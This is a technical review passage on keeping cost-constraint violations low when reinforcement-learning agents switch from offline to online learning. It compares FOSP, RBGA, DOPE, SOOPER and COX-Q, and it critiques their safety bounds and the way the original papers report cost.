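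In tests of three tasks on a real robot arm, the method reduced such failures by 73.1% during online learning and raised performance by 11.3%. Li and colleagues also prove that recovery actions speed up learning, but they assume that safe actions earn more reward on average than risky ones. That is plausible when a failure ruins the task, but it is not true of BallCircle, where the ball can earn more reward by leaving its permitted zone. In general, a task hardly needs a cost limit if safe actions already earn more reward.

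### FOSP: a world model and an estimate of reachability

*FOSP* (Cao, Xin and colleagues, 2025) goes further by keeping a complete offline policy, trained for both reward and safety, alongside the new one. It is designed for robots whose only input is camera images. Its world model compresses each 64-by-64-pixel image into a compact state, then predicts the next state, the reward and the cost. The policy and critics can therefore train on 15-step sequences that the model predicts from logged states, as well as on the log itself.

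FOSP uses the asymmetric loss from implicit Q-learning to avoid overestimating the reward of unfamiliar actions. Cao and colleagues say that this loss uses only actions from the data. But their formula applies it to actions that the current policy takes inside the world model, so it protects less against overestimation than the original method does.

FOSP also learns a reachability estimate, the probability that the agent enters an unsafe state at any point if it follows policy π from state s:

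$$u^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\max_t \mathbf{1}[s_t \text{ is unsafe}]\Big].$$

This differs from expected cost. The earlier example agent, which spends 100 steps in a hazard in 1% of its episodes, has an expected cost of 1 but a reachability estimate of only 0.01. The estimate also differs from the optimal feasibility value V_h^*, because it describes one particular policy and so has to change whenever that policy does. (Implementers should check its direction, since an earlier version of *FOSP* by Cao, Xin and colleagues (2024) switches partway through to the probability of no violation.)

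The offline objective uses u to shift the policy's aim from reward to safety:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[(1-u)\big(A^r(s,a) - \Phi\big) - u\,A^c(s,a)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{log}}) \le \epsilon.$$

Here A^r and A^c are the extra reward and extra cost of an action compared with the policy's average in that state. Φ is a penalty with its own multiplier that pushes expected cost towards zero, and the constraint keeps the policy close to π_log, the policy that produced the log. Cao and colleagues call a state feasible only if the expected cost from there is zero, so FOSP allows no cost budget above zero.

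In practice, the policy imitates logged actions with the weight

$$w = (1-u)\,e^{\beta_1 A^r} + u\,e^{-\beta_2 A^c}.$$

With both β values at 10, an action with an extra reward of 0.1 and an extra cost of 0.2 has a weight of about 2.5 in a state with u = 0.1. The policy therefore imitates it more strongly than an average action, which has a weight of 1. In a state with u = 0.9, the same action's weight falls to 0.4.

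### Whether cost affects the choice

For online learning, Cao and colleagues adapt policy expansion, the scheme that Chen and colleagues compared with Marvel. Zhang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Policy Expansion for Bridging Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, devised it for problems without a cost limit. Their agent picks the action a_i, proposed by policy i, with probability

$$P(a_i) = \frac{\exp\!\big(Q(s,a_i)/\alpha\big)}{\sum_j \exp\!\big(Q(s,a_j)/\alpha\big)}.$$

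The method is more likely to choose the action with the higher predicted reward, especially when the temperature α is low. It does not use cost to make this choice. Zhang and colleagues found that performance fell when they let the old policy keep learning, and also when they discarded the offline critic.

FOSP does bring cost into the choice. Its version, called safe policy expansion, replaces Q with

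$$\tilde Q(s,a) = \frac{Q(s,a)}{Q_{\max}} - \frac{Q_c(s,a)}{C_{\max}},$$

where Q_max and C_max are the largest possible discounted reward and cost. The formula contains neither a cost limit nor the cost that the agent has already incurred in the episode.

At the published settings, the effect of cost is also tiny. If rewards are never negative, the score lies between −1 and 1, so two actions can differ by at most 2. Cao and colleagues list a temperature of 10, which reduces this to a difference of 0.2 in the exponent. Even if one action had the highest possible reward and no cost, and the other had no reward and the highest possible cost, the agent would pick the better one only 55% of the time. For realistic differences, the probability would be close to 50%.

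The 10 may be an inverse temperature that multiplies the score instead of dividing it. β₁ and β₂ appear as temperatures in the same list of settings, and they multiply. If the 10 does too, a difference of 0.1 between two scores would give the better action a 73% chance of being chosen, compared with 50.2% under the formula as printed. The agent would still often execute the worse action, whereas Recovery RL never executes an action over the risk threshold.

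If the formula is right as printed, something else must keep FOSP's cost low, most likely the training of the new policy, which uses the world model, the pretrained critics and the reachability estimate. Chen and colleagues' tests also suggest this, since policy expansion without those parts far exceeded the cost limit on all four ball and car tasks. However, Cao and colleagues found that removing safe policy expansion made the start of online learning less stable, though they tested this on only one task.

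### FOSP in simulation and on a robot arm

The simulated tests used five Safety Gymnasium navigation tasks, each with a log of 200 safe, 200 unsafe and 200 random episodes. The table shows averages over five random seeds.

| Task | Offline reward | Reward after 20,000 steps | Reward after 500,000 steps | Offline cost | Cost after 20,000 steps | Cost after 100,000 steps | Cost after 500,000 steps |
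|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 18.7 | 18.7 | 21.5 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| PointButton1 | 14.7 | 13.4 | 18.1 | 9.6 | 8.6 | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| PointPush1 | 4.1 | 7.3 | 13.3 | 18.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| PointGoal2 | 8.1 | 10.3 | 13.6 | 7.6 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| CarGoal2 | 10.1 | 9.1 | 14.5 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

By the end, reward was higher and cost was lower than with the offline policy on every task. Final reward averaged 16.2 and final cost about 0.5. SafeDreamer, which uses a similar world model with a Lagrange multiplier and fine-tunes a single policy, reached a reward of 12.5 at a cost of 1.0. A version of Recovery RL with a learned model reached 6.9 at a cost of 0.9.

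Results were less uniform over the first 20,000 steps. On PointGoal1, cost more than doubled while reward stayed the same, a small violation spike for a method that aims for zero cost. Reward fell at first on PointButton1 and CarGoal2. The figures are snapshots, so they don't show how cost changed between the start and step 20,000.

When Cao and colleagues trained FOSP on safe episodes alone, the policy unexpectedly became reckless, because the world model had learned that no action ever violates a safety constraint. Training on unsafe episodes alone made the policy too cautious to do the task. FOSP therefore depends on recorded violations, as Recovery RL does.

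In the real-world test, a robot arm had to touch a target without hitting obstacles. An operator recorded 200 episodes by remote control, and the arm touched an obstacle in 50 of them. After offline training, Cao and colleagues changed the shape of the obstacles, the shape of the target or the number of obstacles, then fine-tuned the policy for 40 gradient steps. They tested the policy 20 times on each new task at each stage.

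| New task | Success before | Success during | Success after | Collisions before | Collisions during | Collisions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 45% | 65% | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| 2 | 30% | 35% | 60% | 50% | 45% | 30% |
| 3 | 20% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 40% | 20% |

Across the three tasks, the arm collided in 32 of 60 tests before fine-tuning, 25 during it and 14 afterwards. The first drop could be chance, but the overall improvement is probably real. Violations didn't spike, mainly because the offline policy was already so unsafe on the new tasks. Choosing between two actions can't prevent a collision when both lead to one. Cao and colleagues write in an appendix that FOSP can learn these tasks with zero constraint violations, which is hard to reconcile with a collision rate of at least 40% during fine-tuning. They also acknowledge that the results on the arm were unstable and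 sensitive to the learning rate.

### RBGA: counting what the episode has already cost

FOSP would choose in the same way after an episode had incurred a cost of 28 as after a cost of 0. With a limit of 30 per episode, that seems wrong. Residual-Budget Guide Arbitration (RBGA), which Yu and colleagues developed for robotic hands, keeps count. Before step t, the remaining budget is

$$b_t = d - \sum_{j=0}^{t-1} c_j,$$

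where d is the cost limit and c_j is the cost of an earlier step. (The paper allows for discounting but sets the discount factor to 1 here, which also avoids comparing a discounted prediction with an undiscounted limit.)

The frozen guide and the online policy each propose an action. RBGA then estimates the cost-to-go of both, q_g for the guide's action and q_o for the online policy's. Each is the expected cost from now until the end of the episode if the agent executes that action and the online policy does everything afterwards. A margin ζ sets how much more the guide's action may cost than the alternative. While the guide is eligible to act, the rule is:

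1. Execute the guide's action if q_g is no greater than either b_t or q_o + ζ.
2. If the guide's action fails that test but q_o is within b_t, execute the online policy's action.
3. If both estimates exceed b_t, execute the action with the lower one.

Suppose the cost limit is 30, the episode has already accumulated a cost of 22, and the margin is 1, as in the experiments. The remaining budget is 8.

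| Guide's estimate | Online policy's estimate | Highest guide estimate the rule accepts | Action executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | 6 | Online policy's |
| 5.5 | 5 | 6 | Guide's |
| 7.5 | 9 | 8 | Guide's |
| 12 | 10 | 8 | Online policy's |

In the first row, the guide's action fits the budget, but its cost is too far above the alternative's. In the last row, neither action fits the budget, so the agent takes the one with the lower cost and should finish the episode with a total cost of about 32.

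Reward doesn't appear in the rule. If both actions are equally safe, the guide's wins even when the online policy has found a better one. The online policy gets its turn through the schedule described earlier, which makes the guide eligible only for a random number of steps up to a falling cap. After i training updates, the cap is

$$H_i = \text{round}\big(75 \cdot \max(0,\; 1 - i/40{,}000)\big),$$

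so it starts at the full episode length of 75 steps and reaches zero after 40,000 of the 100,000 updates. From then on, the online policy acts alone.

### Both estimates assume the online policy finishes

In GOLD, the guide can leave the agent in a state that only the guide could handle safely. The assumption behind q_g and q_o addresses this weakness. RBGA would assign a high estimated cost to an action that leads to such a state, because the online policy would have to act from there.

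But the guide often does continue, and then assuming otherwise can lead to the worse choice. Suppose 8 units of budget remain, and the guide could finish the episode at a cost of 4. The online policy still performs poorly, so the estimated cost is 20 after the guide's action and 18 after the online policy's action. Both exceed the budget, so RBGA executes the online policy's action because its estimate is lower. A third estimate, for the guide finishing the episode, would have identified the safe option.

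The cost estimates come from two networks that are separate from SAC-Lag's cost critics and learn only from online experience. RBGA averages their predictions, whereas SAC-Lag uses the higher of its two critics' predictions. The average has no built-in bias toward overestimating cost, so if the networks underestimate it, both actions may pass the budget check when neither should.

### How well RBGA worked

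Yu and colleagues tested RBGA on four simulated tasks from ReDMan, a collection of safety tests for robotic hands. In two of them, a pair of hands passes a ball to a target, and in the other two, one hand throws an object and the other catches it. The agent incurs cost when it moves one or more joints of an index finger outside a permitted range. They replaced ReDMan's original cost, which is either 0 or 1, with a continuous one that gives the agent more information to learn from.

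Implicit Q-learning trained the guide on a million logged transitions per task, and SAC-Lag trained the online policy. The six comparison methods were:

- two versions of Jump-Start, one with a random guide horizon and one with a horizon that shrinks in stages;
- policy expansion with a cost penalty in its selection formula;
- SO2, which fine-tunes the offline policy on a mixture of logged and new data;
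- a plain warm start;
- SAC-Lag from scratch.

This version of policy expansion weights predicted cost by the Lagrange multiplier, which starts at 0.001, so cost has almost no influence on its choice of action at first.

RBGA achieved higher reward and success rates than all six on the four tasks, and its cost stayed close to the limit, though sometimes somewhat above it. The evidence is curves from three random seeds, without a table of numbers. Yu and colleagues left out GOLD and FOSP because their designs differ too much for a direct comparison, so nobody has yet shown whether counting the budget works better than FOSP's choice on the same task.

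The most informative test removed only the budget-based choice. The full method came within the limit earlier than this reduced version and lost no reward, so the budget-based choice seems to help, mainly early in training. The reduced version also came within the limit eventually, so much of RBGA's final performance probably comes from the gradual schedule and SAC-Lag.

The method also worked with a different learning algorithm, DDPG-Lag, although on one task reward dipped early in training and then recovered. On two more simulated tasks, closing a drawer and moving an object with a mobile arm, cost stayed within or near the limit. Yu and colleagues then used a trained policy to grasp a cube with a real robotic hand. All the learning had taken place in simulation, so this test did not measure violations while a real robot learns online.

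### What the cost bound allows

Yu and colleagues prove a bound on how far RBGA can exceed the limit. Let C(π) be the expected episode cost of the two policies combined, C(π_o) that of the online policy alone, and ε_C the largest error in the cost estimates. Without discounting, the bound is

$$\big[C(\pi)-d\big]_+ \;\le\; \big[C(\pi_o)-d\big]_+ + (\zeta + 2\varepsilon_C)\sum_{t=0}^{H_i-1}\frac{H_i-t}{H_i+1},$$

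where [x]₊ again replaces negative values with zero. The fraction is the probability that the guide is still eligible at step t, and the sum comes to H_i/2, the average number of steps for which the guide may act.

At the start of training, H_i is 75. With a margin of 1 and perfect estimates, the last term is 37.5, which is more than the limit of 30. An online policy exactly at its limit could therefore have an expected cost of 67.5 when combined with the guide, and the theorem would still hold. If the estimates can be wrong by 2, the last term grows to 187.5. Even with perfect estimates, it doesn't fall to 3, a tenth of the limit, until about 36,500 updates, when the guide has little influence left.

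The allowance is so large because the bound counts a full margin of 1 from the guide at every eligible step and leaves out the budget check. The rule accepts a guide action only if the cost so far plus the estimated remaining cost is within the limit. It would therefore never exceed the limit in a fully predictable environment with perfect estimates and an online policy that starts within the limit.

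The result is different when an episode's cost depends on chance. Suppose the budget is 30 and the online policy alone would incur a cost of 10 in half its episodes and 50 in the other half, for an average of 30. If it becomes clear early which kind of episode this is, the guide can add up to 20 to each low-cost episode without exceeding the budget. Those episodes then cost 30, the others still cost 50, and the average rises to 40. Excess cost doesn't change, since the low-cost episodes stay within the budget. RBGA's rule therefore suits a limit on each episode better than the limit on expected cost that the theorem addresses.

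The first term on the right of the bound is a bigger problem at the handover. It takes the online policy's own violation as given, and the online policy starts untrained. If that policy would incur a cost of 80 by itself, the bound allows an expected cost of 117.5, even with perfect estimates. The theorem limits only what the guide adds, although the online policy is the more likely source of violations early in training.

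It also assumes that the online policy stays the same throughout an episode. In the experiments, ten updates follow every eight steps, so a 75-step episode can span about 90 updates. A second theorem covers this case by adding every increase in expected cost that the updates cause. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not limit those increases.

### The episodes before the rule applies

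None of these guarantees covers the first online episodes, because RBGA doesn't yet use the budget to select actions. It starts doing so 2,000 updates after the initial collection of 500,000 transitions, when the cost estimates have had some training. Those updates take about another 820,000 steps with 512 simulated robots running in parallel.

The agent takes about 1.3 million steps in total, or at least 17,600 episodes, before RBGA compares any action with the remaining budget. That is about 3% of RBGA's full training, so a spike in violations during those steps would occupy a very small part of a training curve.

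During this period, the guide controls about half the steps on average, and an untrained or barely trained policy controls the rest. Letting the guide run whole episodes would make the cost more predictable, but the buffer would then contain no actions from the online policy. The cost estimates would have to extrapolate to those actions, which are the ones the rule is used to assess.

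## What a guarantee of no violation would require

None of the methods described so far, including RBGA with its cost bound, guarantees that an agent will stay within its cost limit from the first online episode. Some methods for simpler problems offer a stronger guarantee that, with a chosen probability such as 95%, the expected cost of every policy the agent runs will stay within the limit.

An agent with no information about its environment can't guarantee that its first policy is safe. *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) therefore treats a safe starting policy as a necessary assumption. It also assumes that this policy's expected cost is known to the agent and strictly below the limit. The gap between that cost and the limit gives the agent room to try new behaviour.

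### Spending the margin

Suppose the BallCircle policy of Chen and colleagues has a known expected cost of 11, the limit is 20, and a new policy would cost 90. If the agent picks the new policy at random for a share p of its episodes, its expected cost stays within the limit as long as

$$(1-p)\cdot 11 + p \cdot 90 \le 20, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \le \frac{9}{79} \approx 0.114.$$

The new policy may therefore run in at most 11% of episodes. In practice the agent doesn't know the figure of 90, so it has to use the highest cost that is plausible given its data. If each of the 200 steps can cost at most 1, this starts at 200 and falls as data accumulate and the policy improves.

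| Highest plausible cost of the new policy | Largest share of episodes |
|---|---|
| 200 | 5% |
| 90 | 11% |
| 40 | 31% |
| 25 | 64% |
| 20 | 100% |

This rule keeps the expected cost within the limit, but single episodes can still exceed it. If every episode under the new policy costs 90, each one exceeds the limit by 70, and the excess across all episodes is about 800 per 100 episodes.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, compare two ways of mixing policies. Their EpsMix algorithm picks one policy at the start of each episode, as above, and they acknowledge that the chosen policy may miss the required threshold. Their StepMix algorithm uses the safe policy for the first h steps of an episode and the new policy for the rest, with h as small as a pessimistic estimate allows. StepMix spreads the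 risk more evenly but, like EpsMix, guarantees only an expected value.

### OptPess-LP and DOPE

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, turn this argument into an algorithm called OptPess-LP. It works for problems with a short, finite list of S states and A actions and episodes of H steps. Before each episode, it does the following:

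1. It estimates transition probabilities, rewards and costs from past episodes. Each estimate gets an error margin β that shrinks with the square root of the number of times the agent has taken that action in that state, at that step of the episode.
2. It raises every estimated cost by (1 + HS)β, so that unfamiliar actions look dangerous. It also raises every estimated reward, so that they look worth trying.
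3. It calculates the safe policy's cost from the raised estimates. If the result is not below the midpoint between that policy's true cost and the limit (15.5 in the BallCircle example), the agent runs the safe policy again.
4. Otherwise, a linear program finds the policy with the highest raised reward among those whose raised cost is within the limit.

With high probability, the raised cost is never below the true cost, so every policy chosen this way is safe. Only the proof uses mixing. It shows that some mixture of the safe policy and the best policy always passes the test in step 4, and that this mixture's estimated reward is at least as high as the best policy's true reward. The linear program must therefore find a policy whose estimated reward is at least as high as the mixture's.

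The raised costs can be extremely pessimistic. For example, a task might have three states, two actions and six steps, and run for 10,000 episodes at 95% confidence. The agent must then take an action about 7,100 times in the same state and at the same step before the added cost falls below 1, the most a step can really cost.

Bura and colleagues found that OptPess-LP hardly explores. Their algorithm, DOPE, adds a second kind of optimism by choosing a policy together with the most favourable transition probabilities that the data allow. A policy might look safe only because of that choice, so the added cost must also cover the resulting error. DOPE's error margins for transitions also shrink faster when outcomes are predictable.

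Both algorithms guarantee no violations, and the total reward they give up grows with the square root of the number of episodes K. For DOPE, leaving out constants and logarithms, this total is at most

$$\frac{S H^3}{d - C_b}\sqrt{A K},$$

where C_b is the safe policy's cost. The bound for OptPess-LP is larger by a factor of √S. Halving the margin d − C_b doubles both.

In simulations of two small problems, averaged over 20 runs, neither OptPess-LP nor DOPE broke the limit. A method without pessimism about cost broke it by a large amount. OptPess-LP kept running the safe policy for long stretches, while DOPE stopped using it sooner and gave up less reward.

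DOPE still begins by running only the safe policy, for a number of episodes that grows like

$$\frac{S^2 A H^4}{(d - C_b)^2}.$$

The formula requires about 4,000 episodes for one of the test problems, which had three states, two actions, six steps and a margin of 2.4. It requires about 550,000 for the other, a video buffer with 21 states and ten steps. The theorem doesn't apply to BallCircle, because its states are continuous. Even a crude grid of ten bands for each of its eight state variables and two action components would give 100 million states and 100 actions, and the formula would require about 2 × 10²⁵ episodes.

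### When no safe policy is known

When no safe policy is known, theorists settle for limiting the total violation. Liu, Zhou and colleagues do this with a second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, which requires only a cost below the limit that some policy is known to achieve. The algorithm uses a Lagrange multiplier with a limit that starts out stricter than the real one and loosens over time. The total violation then stays below a constant, however long learning continues.

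That constant gives little protection at the handover. It applies to a sum in which cautious episodes cancel violations, and the paper states that the algorithm breaks the limit in its first episodes. The constant can also be very large. In the three-state problem above, the proof guarantees that the tightened limit is achievable only after about 36 million episodes, and it allows violations until then.

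Two results from 2026 also fall short of guaranteeing no violation. The near-constant bound of Zuo and colleagues doesn't let safe episodes cancel out violations, but their proof limits the violation in each episode only after an initial stretch of learning. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) applies a constraint at every step and assumes only that a safe policy exists, but it also allows violations during exploration and bounds their total.

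### Linear structure instead of a short list of states

*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) extends the zero-violation guarantee to problems with very many states. It assumes linear structure, in which the values the agent has to learn are weighted sums of a fixed set of known features, so the amount of computation doesn't depend on the number of states.

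Their agent runs the safe policy only while it is unsure of that policy's cost. For a simplified problem with one step per episode, they prove that the number of such episodes grows only with the logarithm of K. The agent still has to know a safe policy in advance, but it can estimate the margin by running that policy for a while.

The guarantee on reward is much weaker than the one on safety. Take eight features, 200 steps and a margin of 9, again leaving out constants. The bound on lost reward then exceeds the most an agent could lose until about 2.6 × 10¹⁶ episodes have passed, so before that point the theorem does not rule out an agent that earns nothing.

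All these bounds get worse when the safe policy has a small margin. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) addresses this by having the agent learn a starting policy with a larger margin, while keeping every episode within the constraints as it learns.

### Testing an offline policy

Offline training produces a policy that may be safe, with an estimated cost that may be wrong. To use it as the known safe start, an engineer could freeze it, run it for n episodes and average the costs. Hoeffding's inequality then limits how far the true expected cost C can lie above the measured average Ĉ. If every episode costs between 0 and b, then with probability at least 1 − δ

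$$C \le \hat C + b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For BallCircle, b is 200. If the measured average is 11 and the limit is 20, the last term must be no more than 9. At 95% confidence this takes

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 20}{2}\left(\frac{200}{9}\right)^2 \approx 740 \text{ episodes},$$

or about half as many as Chen and colleagues used for all of their online training on this task. If the average comes out at 12 instead, the number rises to about 940.

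Passing this test shows only that the safe policy's cost is at most 20, which leaves no margin for running a new policy with a higher cost. Showing that it is at most 15.5 takes four times as many episodes, about 2,960. The mixing rule would then allow a new policy with a cost of 90 to run in only 6% of episodes, because the calculation must use the upper bound of 15.5 as the safe policy's cost.

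If the policy is unsafe, the test itself also exceeds the safety limit. A policy with a true expected cost of 40 would build up an excess of at least 14,800 on average over 740 episodes, unless someone stopped the test early.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues give a rule for measuring the safe policy's cost this way, but their printed formula seems to omit the range of an episode's total cost. With BallCircle's numbers, the formula would accept the offline policy after one episode with a cost of 11.

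### Tighter bounds

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, in which every episode costs either 0 or 200. If costs vary less than that, the empirical Bernstein inequality can use the measured variance V:

$$C \le \hat C + \sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{7\,b\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

With a standard deviation of 15, this reduces the 740 episodes to about 270. The last term still depends on the full range, so even a policy with the same cost in every observed episode would need nearly 200 episodes.

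Many researchers use a normal approximation instead. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) explains that strict intervals are usually too pessimistic in practice. With a standard deviation of 15, the approximation requires only eight episodes, but it can miss rare disasters. Suppose a policy has a cost of 11 in 94% of episodes and 200 in the rest, for an expected cost of about 22. There is about a 61% chance that all eight test episodes would have a cost of 11, and the policy would then appear to have a constant cost well within its limit.

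### Using the log instead of new episodes

Estimating a policy's cost from episodes that other policies produced is called off-policy evaluation. It would avoid the test episodes altogether. The standard method, importance sampling, weights each logged episode by how much more or less likely the new policy is to take the same actions:

$$w = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{log}}(a_t|s_t)}.$$

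Small differences between the policies multiply over a long episode. If the new policy is at most 2% more likely than the old one to take each logged action, the weight can still reach 1.02²⁰⁰, or about 52. The weighted cost can then be as high as about 10,500 instead of 200, and Hoeffding's inequality requires about two million episodes, while the BallCircle log has 886. Importance sampling also requires the probability with which the old controller chose each action, which many logs don't record.

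Better bounds help, but each has limitations. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) applies the empirical Bernstein inequality to weighted rewards in problems with one decision per episode, so the weights don't multiply across decisions. For continuous actions, *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) notes that the weights can be so extreme that even Bernstein's inequality hardly applies. The paper proposes a bound that gets looser as the new policy moves away from the old one.

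Other methods avoid importance weights. *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) collects all the critics that fit the log well enough and reports the highest and lowest values among them. These bounds are reliable only if the true critic is in the family of functions the method searches. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) learns models of the environment from resampled data and compares their predictions. This needs far less data than importance sampling, but the confidence level is only approximate.

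Li, Huang and colleagues prove that a large enough log can replace a known safe policy. They train a cautious policy on the log and pass it to StepMix, which keeps its guarantee. However, the policy that produced the log must have been safe by a margin. The reckless policy that produced the BallCircle log fails this condition. The proof also covers only small, finite problems. Their experiments used 5,000 and 8,000 logged episodes for a task with five states, five actions and three steps.

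### An offline policy as a fallback

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, come closest to a zero-violation method for the continuous tasks in this field. Their algorithm, SOOPER, keeps an offline policy as a fallback and tracks the cost of the current episode. It executes the new policy's action only if

$$\text{cost so far} + \text{predicted cost if the fallback finishes the episode} < d.$$

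Otherwise the fallback acts. RBGA has no such estimate of what the episode would cost if the guide finished it.

Several neural networks model the environment and predict the cost, with a penalty added wherever they disagree. The new policy trains inside this model, in simulated episodes that end when the rule would call the fallback. The policy then receives a low estimate of the reward the fallback would have earned, so it learns to stay in control where it can safely do better than the fallback.

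Wendl and colleagues prove that expected cost stays within the limit in every episode with high probability. The proof assumes smooth dynamics with known bounds, random noise of a standard form and a model with reliable uncertainty estimates. It also assumes that the fallback is safe, meaning that its expected cost from every state is no higher than that of the best safe policy. A test like the one above, which starts episodes in the usual way, could not show this for states the fallback rarely visits.

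In SOOPER's offline-to-online experiment, the fallback was trained on two million transitions from PointGoal1, a Safety Gym navigation task. SOOPER then stayed within the limit and earned more reward than the methods it was compared with. On a real remote-controlled race car, with a fallback trained in a simulator, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward without exceeding the limit in any of five runs. The simulated results are averages over batches of 128 episodes, so individual episodes may still have exceeded the limit.

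### COX-Q: limiting what exploration adds

Li, Kooij and Spaan's Constrained Optimistic eXploration Q-learning (COX-Q) is a practical approximation that offers no guarantee but doesn't need a safe starting policy. It builds on soft actor-critic and explores by shifting the policy's average action in a promising direction before adding the usual randomness.

The direction depends on predicted cost. Where this is within the limit, COX-Q moves towards higher predicted reward. Where it is over the limit, COX-Q chooses a direction that neither raises predicted cost nor lowers predicted reward. It then limits the length η of the shift. If predicted cost is within the limit and rises at a rate s along the chosen direction,

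$$\eta^* = \min\Big(\eta,\; \frac{d - Q_c}{s}\Big).$$

With a limit of 10, a predicted cost of 8, a rate of 4 and a maximum length of 1, the shift is 0.5. The maximum length shrinks when recent measured cost is above the limit.

This controls only the cost that the shift adds, so if the underlying policy has a cost of 40, the agent still incurs it. Like FOSP's choice between actions, the rule also ignores the cost already incurred in the episode.

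On tasks with a speed limit, training cost stayed close to or below the cost limit of 5 per episode over ten random seeds, especially in the middle and later parts of training. Results were weaker on five navigation tasks, where the cost critic underestimated cost early in training and the agent exceeded its cost limit of 10 before settling below it. The exploration rule made little difference in the navigation tasks used for a further comparison. Li, Kooij and Spaan conclude that underestimated cost, more than exploration, is the main obstacle when costs are rare.

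The tests also included simulated driving, with one training run per method. CAL, one of the rival methods, uses conservative cost estimates, and ORAC explores optimistically without limiting the added cost.

| Scenario | CAL, unsafe events in training | ORAC | COX-Q | CAL, collisions in 2,000 tests | ORAC | COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 1,544 | 3,215 | 1,665 | 186 | 97 | 99 |
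| Intersection | 739 | 3,589 | 1,123 | 23 | 18 | 12 |
| T-junction | 1,675 | 3,837 | 1,794 | 36 | 28 | 21 |

COX-Q had at most about half as many unsafe events as ORAC during training, and its final policy had far fewer collisions than CAL's. But CAL was safer than COX-Q during training in all three scenarios. The training counts also leave out the first 5,120 steps, and the paper acknowledges that COX-Q doesn't control cost effectively while its critics are still unreliable. A warm-started agent has the same difficulty when it switches from logged data to online learning.

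### Whether such caution makes learning too slow

In a run of 1,500 episodes, a fixed share of 11% would give the new policy only about 170 episodes to learn from. The safe policy's episodes add little, because they contain few of the actions the new policy needs to learn about. If the share stayed that low, slow learning would be a decisive objection to this caution.

The share rises as the new policy becomes safer, however, and caution need not slow learning in the long run. Li, Huang and colleagues prove that StepMix loses reward at the same rate as an unconstrained learner, plus an amount that doesn't grow with the number of episodes. But their constraint is a minimum reward, so the policy with the highest reward is automatically safe, which isn't true of BallCircle. For general cost limits, Kitamura and colleagues note that every existing zero-violation method loses reward in proportion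 to the square root of the number of episodes divided by the margin, and nobody knows whether this is avoidable.

The algorithm's design also matters. In a comparison on a four-state task, OptPess-LP never left the safe policy, while DOPE and StepMix did.

A larger margin would also save time. If the offline policy had a cost of 3 instead of 11, Hoeffding's test would need about 210 episodes instead of 740, and a new policy with a cost of 90 could run in about 20% of episodes. An engineer could aim for a larger margin by training the offline policy against a stricter limit than the real one, but such a policy usually earns less reward while it is running. Bura and colleagues found that less cautious starting policies gave up less reward overall, though the difference was modest.

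SOOPER's results on the race car suggest that an agent can learn at a useful speed when it switches to its fallback during an episode and practises in a learned model. In exchange, SOOPER gives up certainty about the fallback. A proper test of the fallback needs 740 episodes, and whether that takes too long depends on the task. The test takes just over 12 hours if an episode lasts a minute, but it needs 740 patients if each episode is one patient's course of treatment.

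## What published experiments show about violations early in online learning

Practical methods such as Marvel and RBGA have no usable safety guarantee for the switch to online learning, so engineers have to judge their early safety from experiments. Published experiments show that violations happen soon after online learning starts, but they rarely show how large the violations are, because most papers report the constraint cost of a few policies sampled during training rather than the cost incurred while learning.

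### How five studies report cost

The table covers the four main offline-to-online methods and *Failure-Aware RL*, a 2026 study of robot arms.

| Method | Cost limit | Seeds | When the paper gives cost | Training episodes or separate tests | Peak, excess or total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOLD | No number | Not stated | One figure per task; learning curves for two of nine tasks | Held-out scenes for driving; otherwise not stated | None |
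| FOSP | No number; aims for zero | 5 | Start and end in the main table; six points in an appendix; curves | Not stated for simulation; 20 tests per stage on the robot | Average cost over training |
| Marvel | 20 | 5 | Offline, after 20% of training and at the end; curves without step 0 | Not stated | Total cost, plotted against best reward |
| RBGA | 30 | 3 | Curves only | Some captions mention "online testing" | None |
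| Failure-Aware RL | None; every failure counts | 3 | Once, for the whole run | Training episodes | Total failures |

None of the five reports peak cost or excess cost.

Li and colleagues, who developed GOLD, conclude that its guide prevents repeated exposure to hazards while the new policy explores. This claim is about training, but their main table gives only one cost for each method and task. For the driving task, they trained on 10,000 recorded scenes and tested on 1,000 others, so the average cost of 1.15 probably comes from the test scenes. The paper does not report the number of collisions during training.

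FOSP, by Cao and colleagues, has the best information on when violations occur. Its main table gives safety costs only before and after online learning, so it doesn't show the early rise on PointGoal1. In an appendix, they report that cost on that task was still 2.7 after 50,000 steps. They also moved a policy trained on PointGoal1 to the harder PointGoal2, and acknowledge that cost was slightly higher at first before it fell.

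Cao and colleagues also plot cost regret, which is the same measure as Ray and colleagues' cost rate. Because it averages cost over training, it can hide a rise in cost just after the switch to online learning, as the PointGoal1 figures show. Linear interpolation between the points in the appendix gives an average episode cost of about 2.2 over the first 100,000 steps, above the offline policy's 1.45. The average over all 500,000 steps is about 0.65, less than half the offline figure. Their plots continue to 750,000 steps, which would dilute the early rise further.

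It is unclear which policy RBGA's curves describe. If they come from tests of the online policy alone, they miss the constraint cost of the combined guide and online policy, which controls the robot while the guide is still active. The curves may also leave out the initial data collection, if Yu and colleagues plot them against training iterations.

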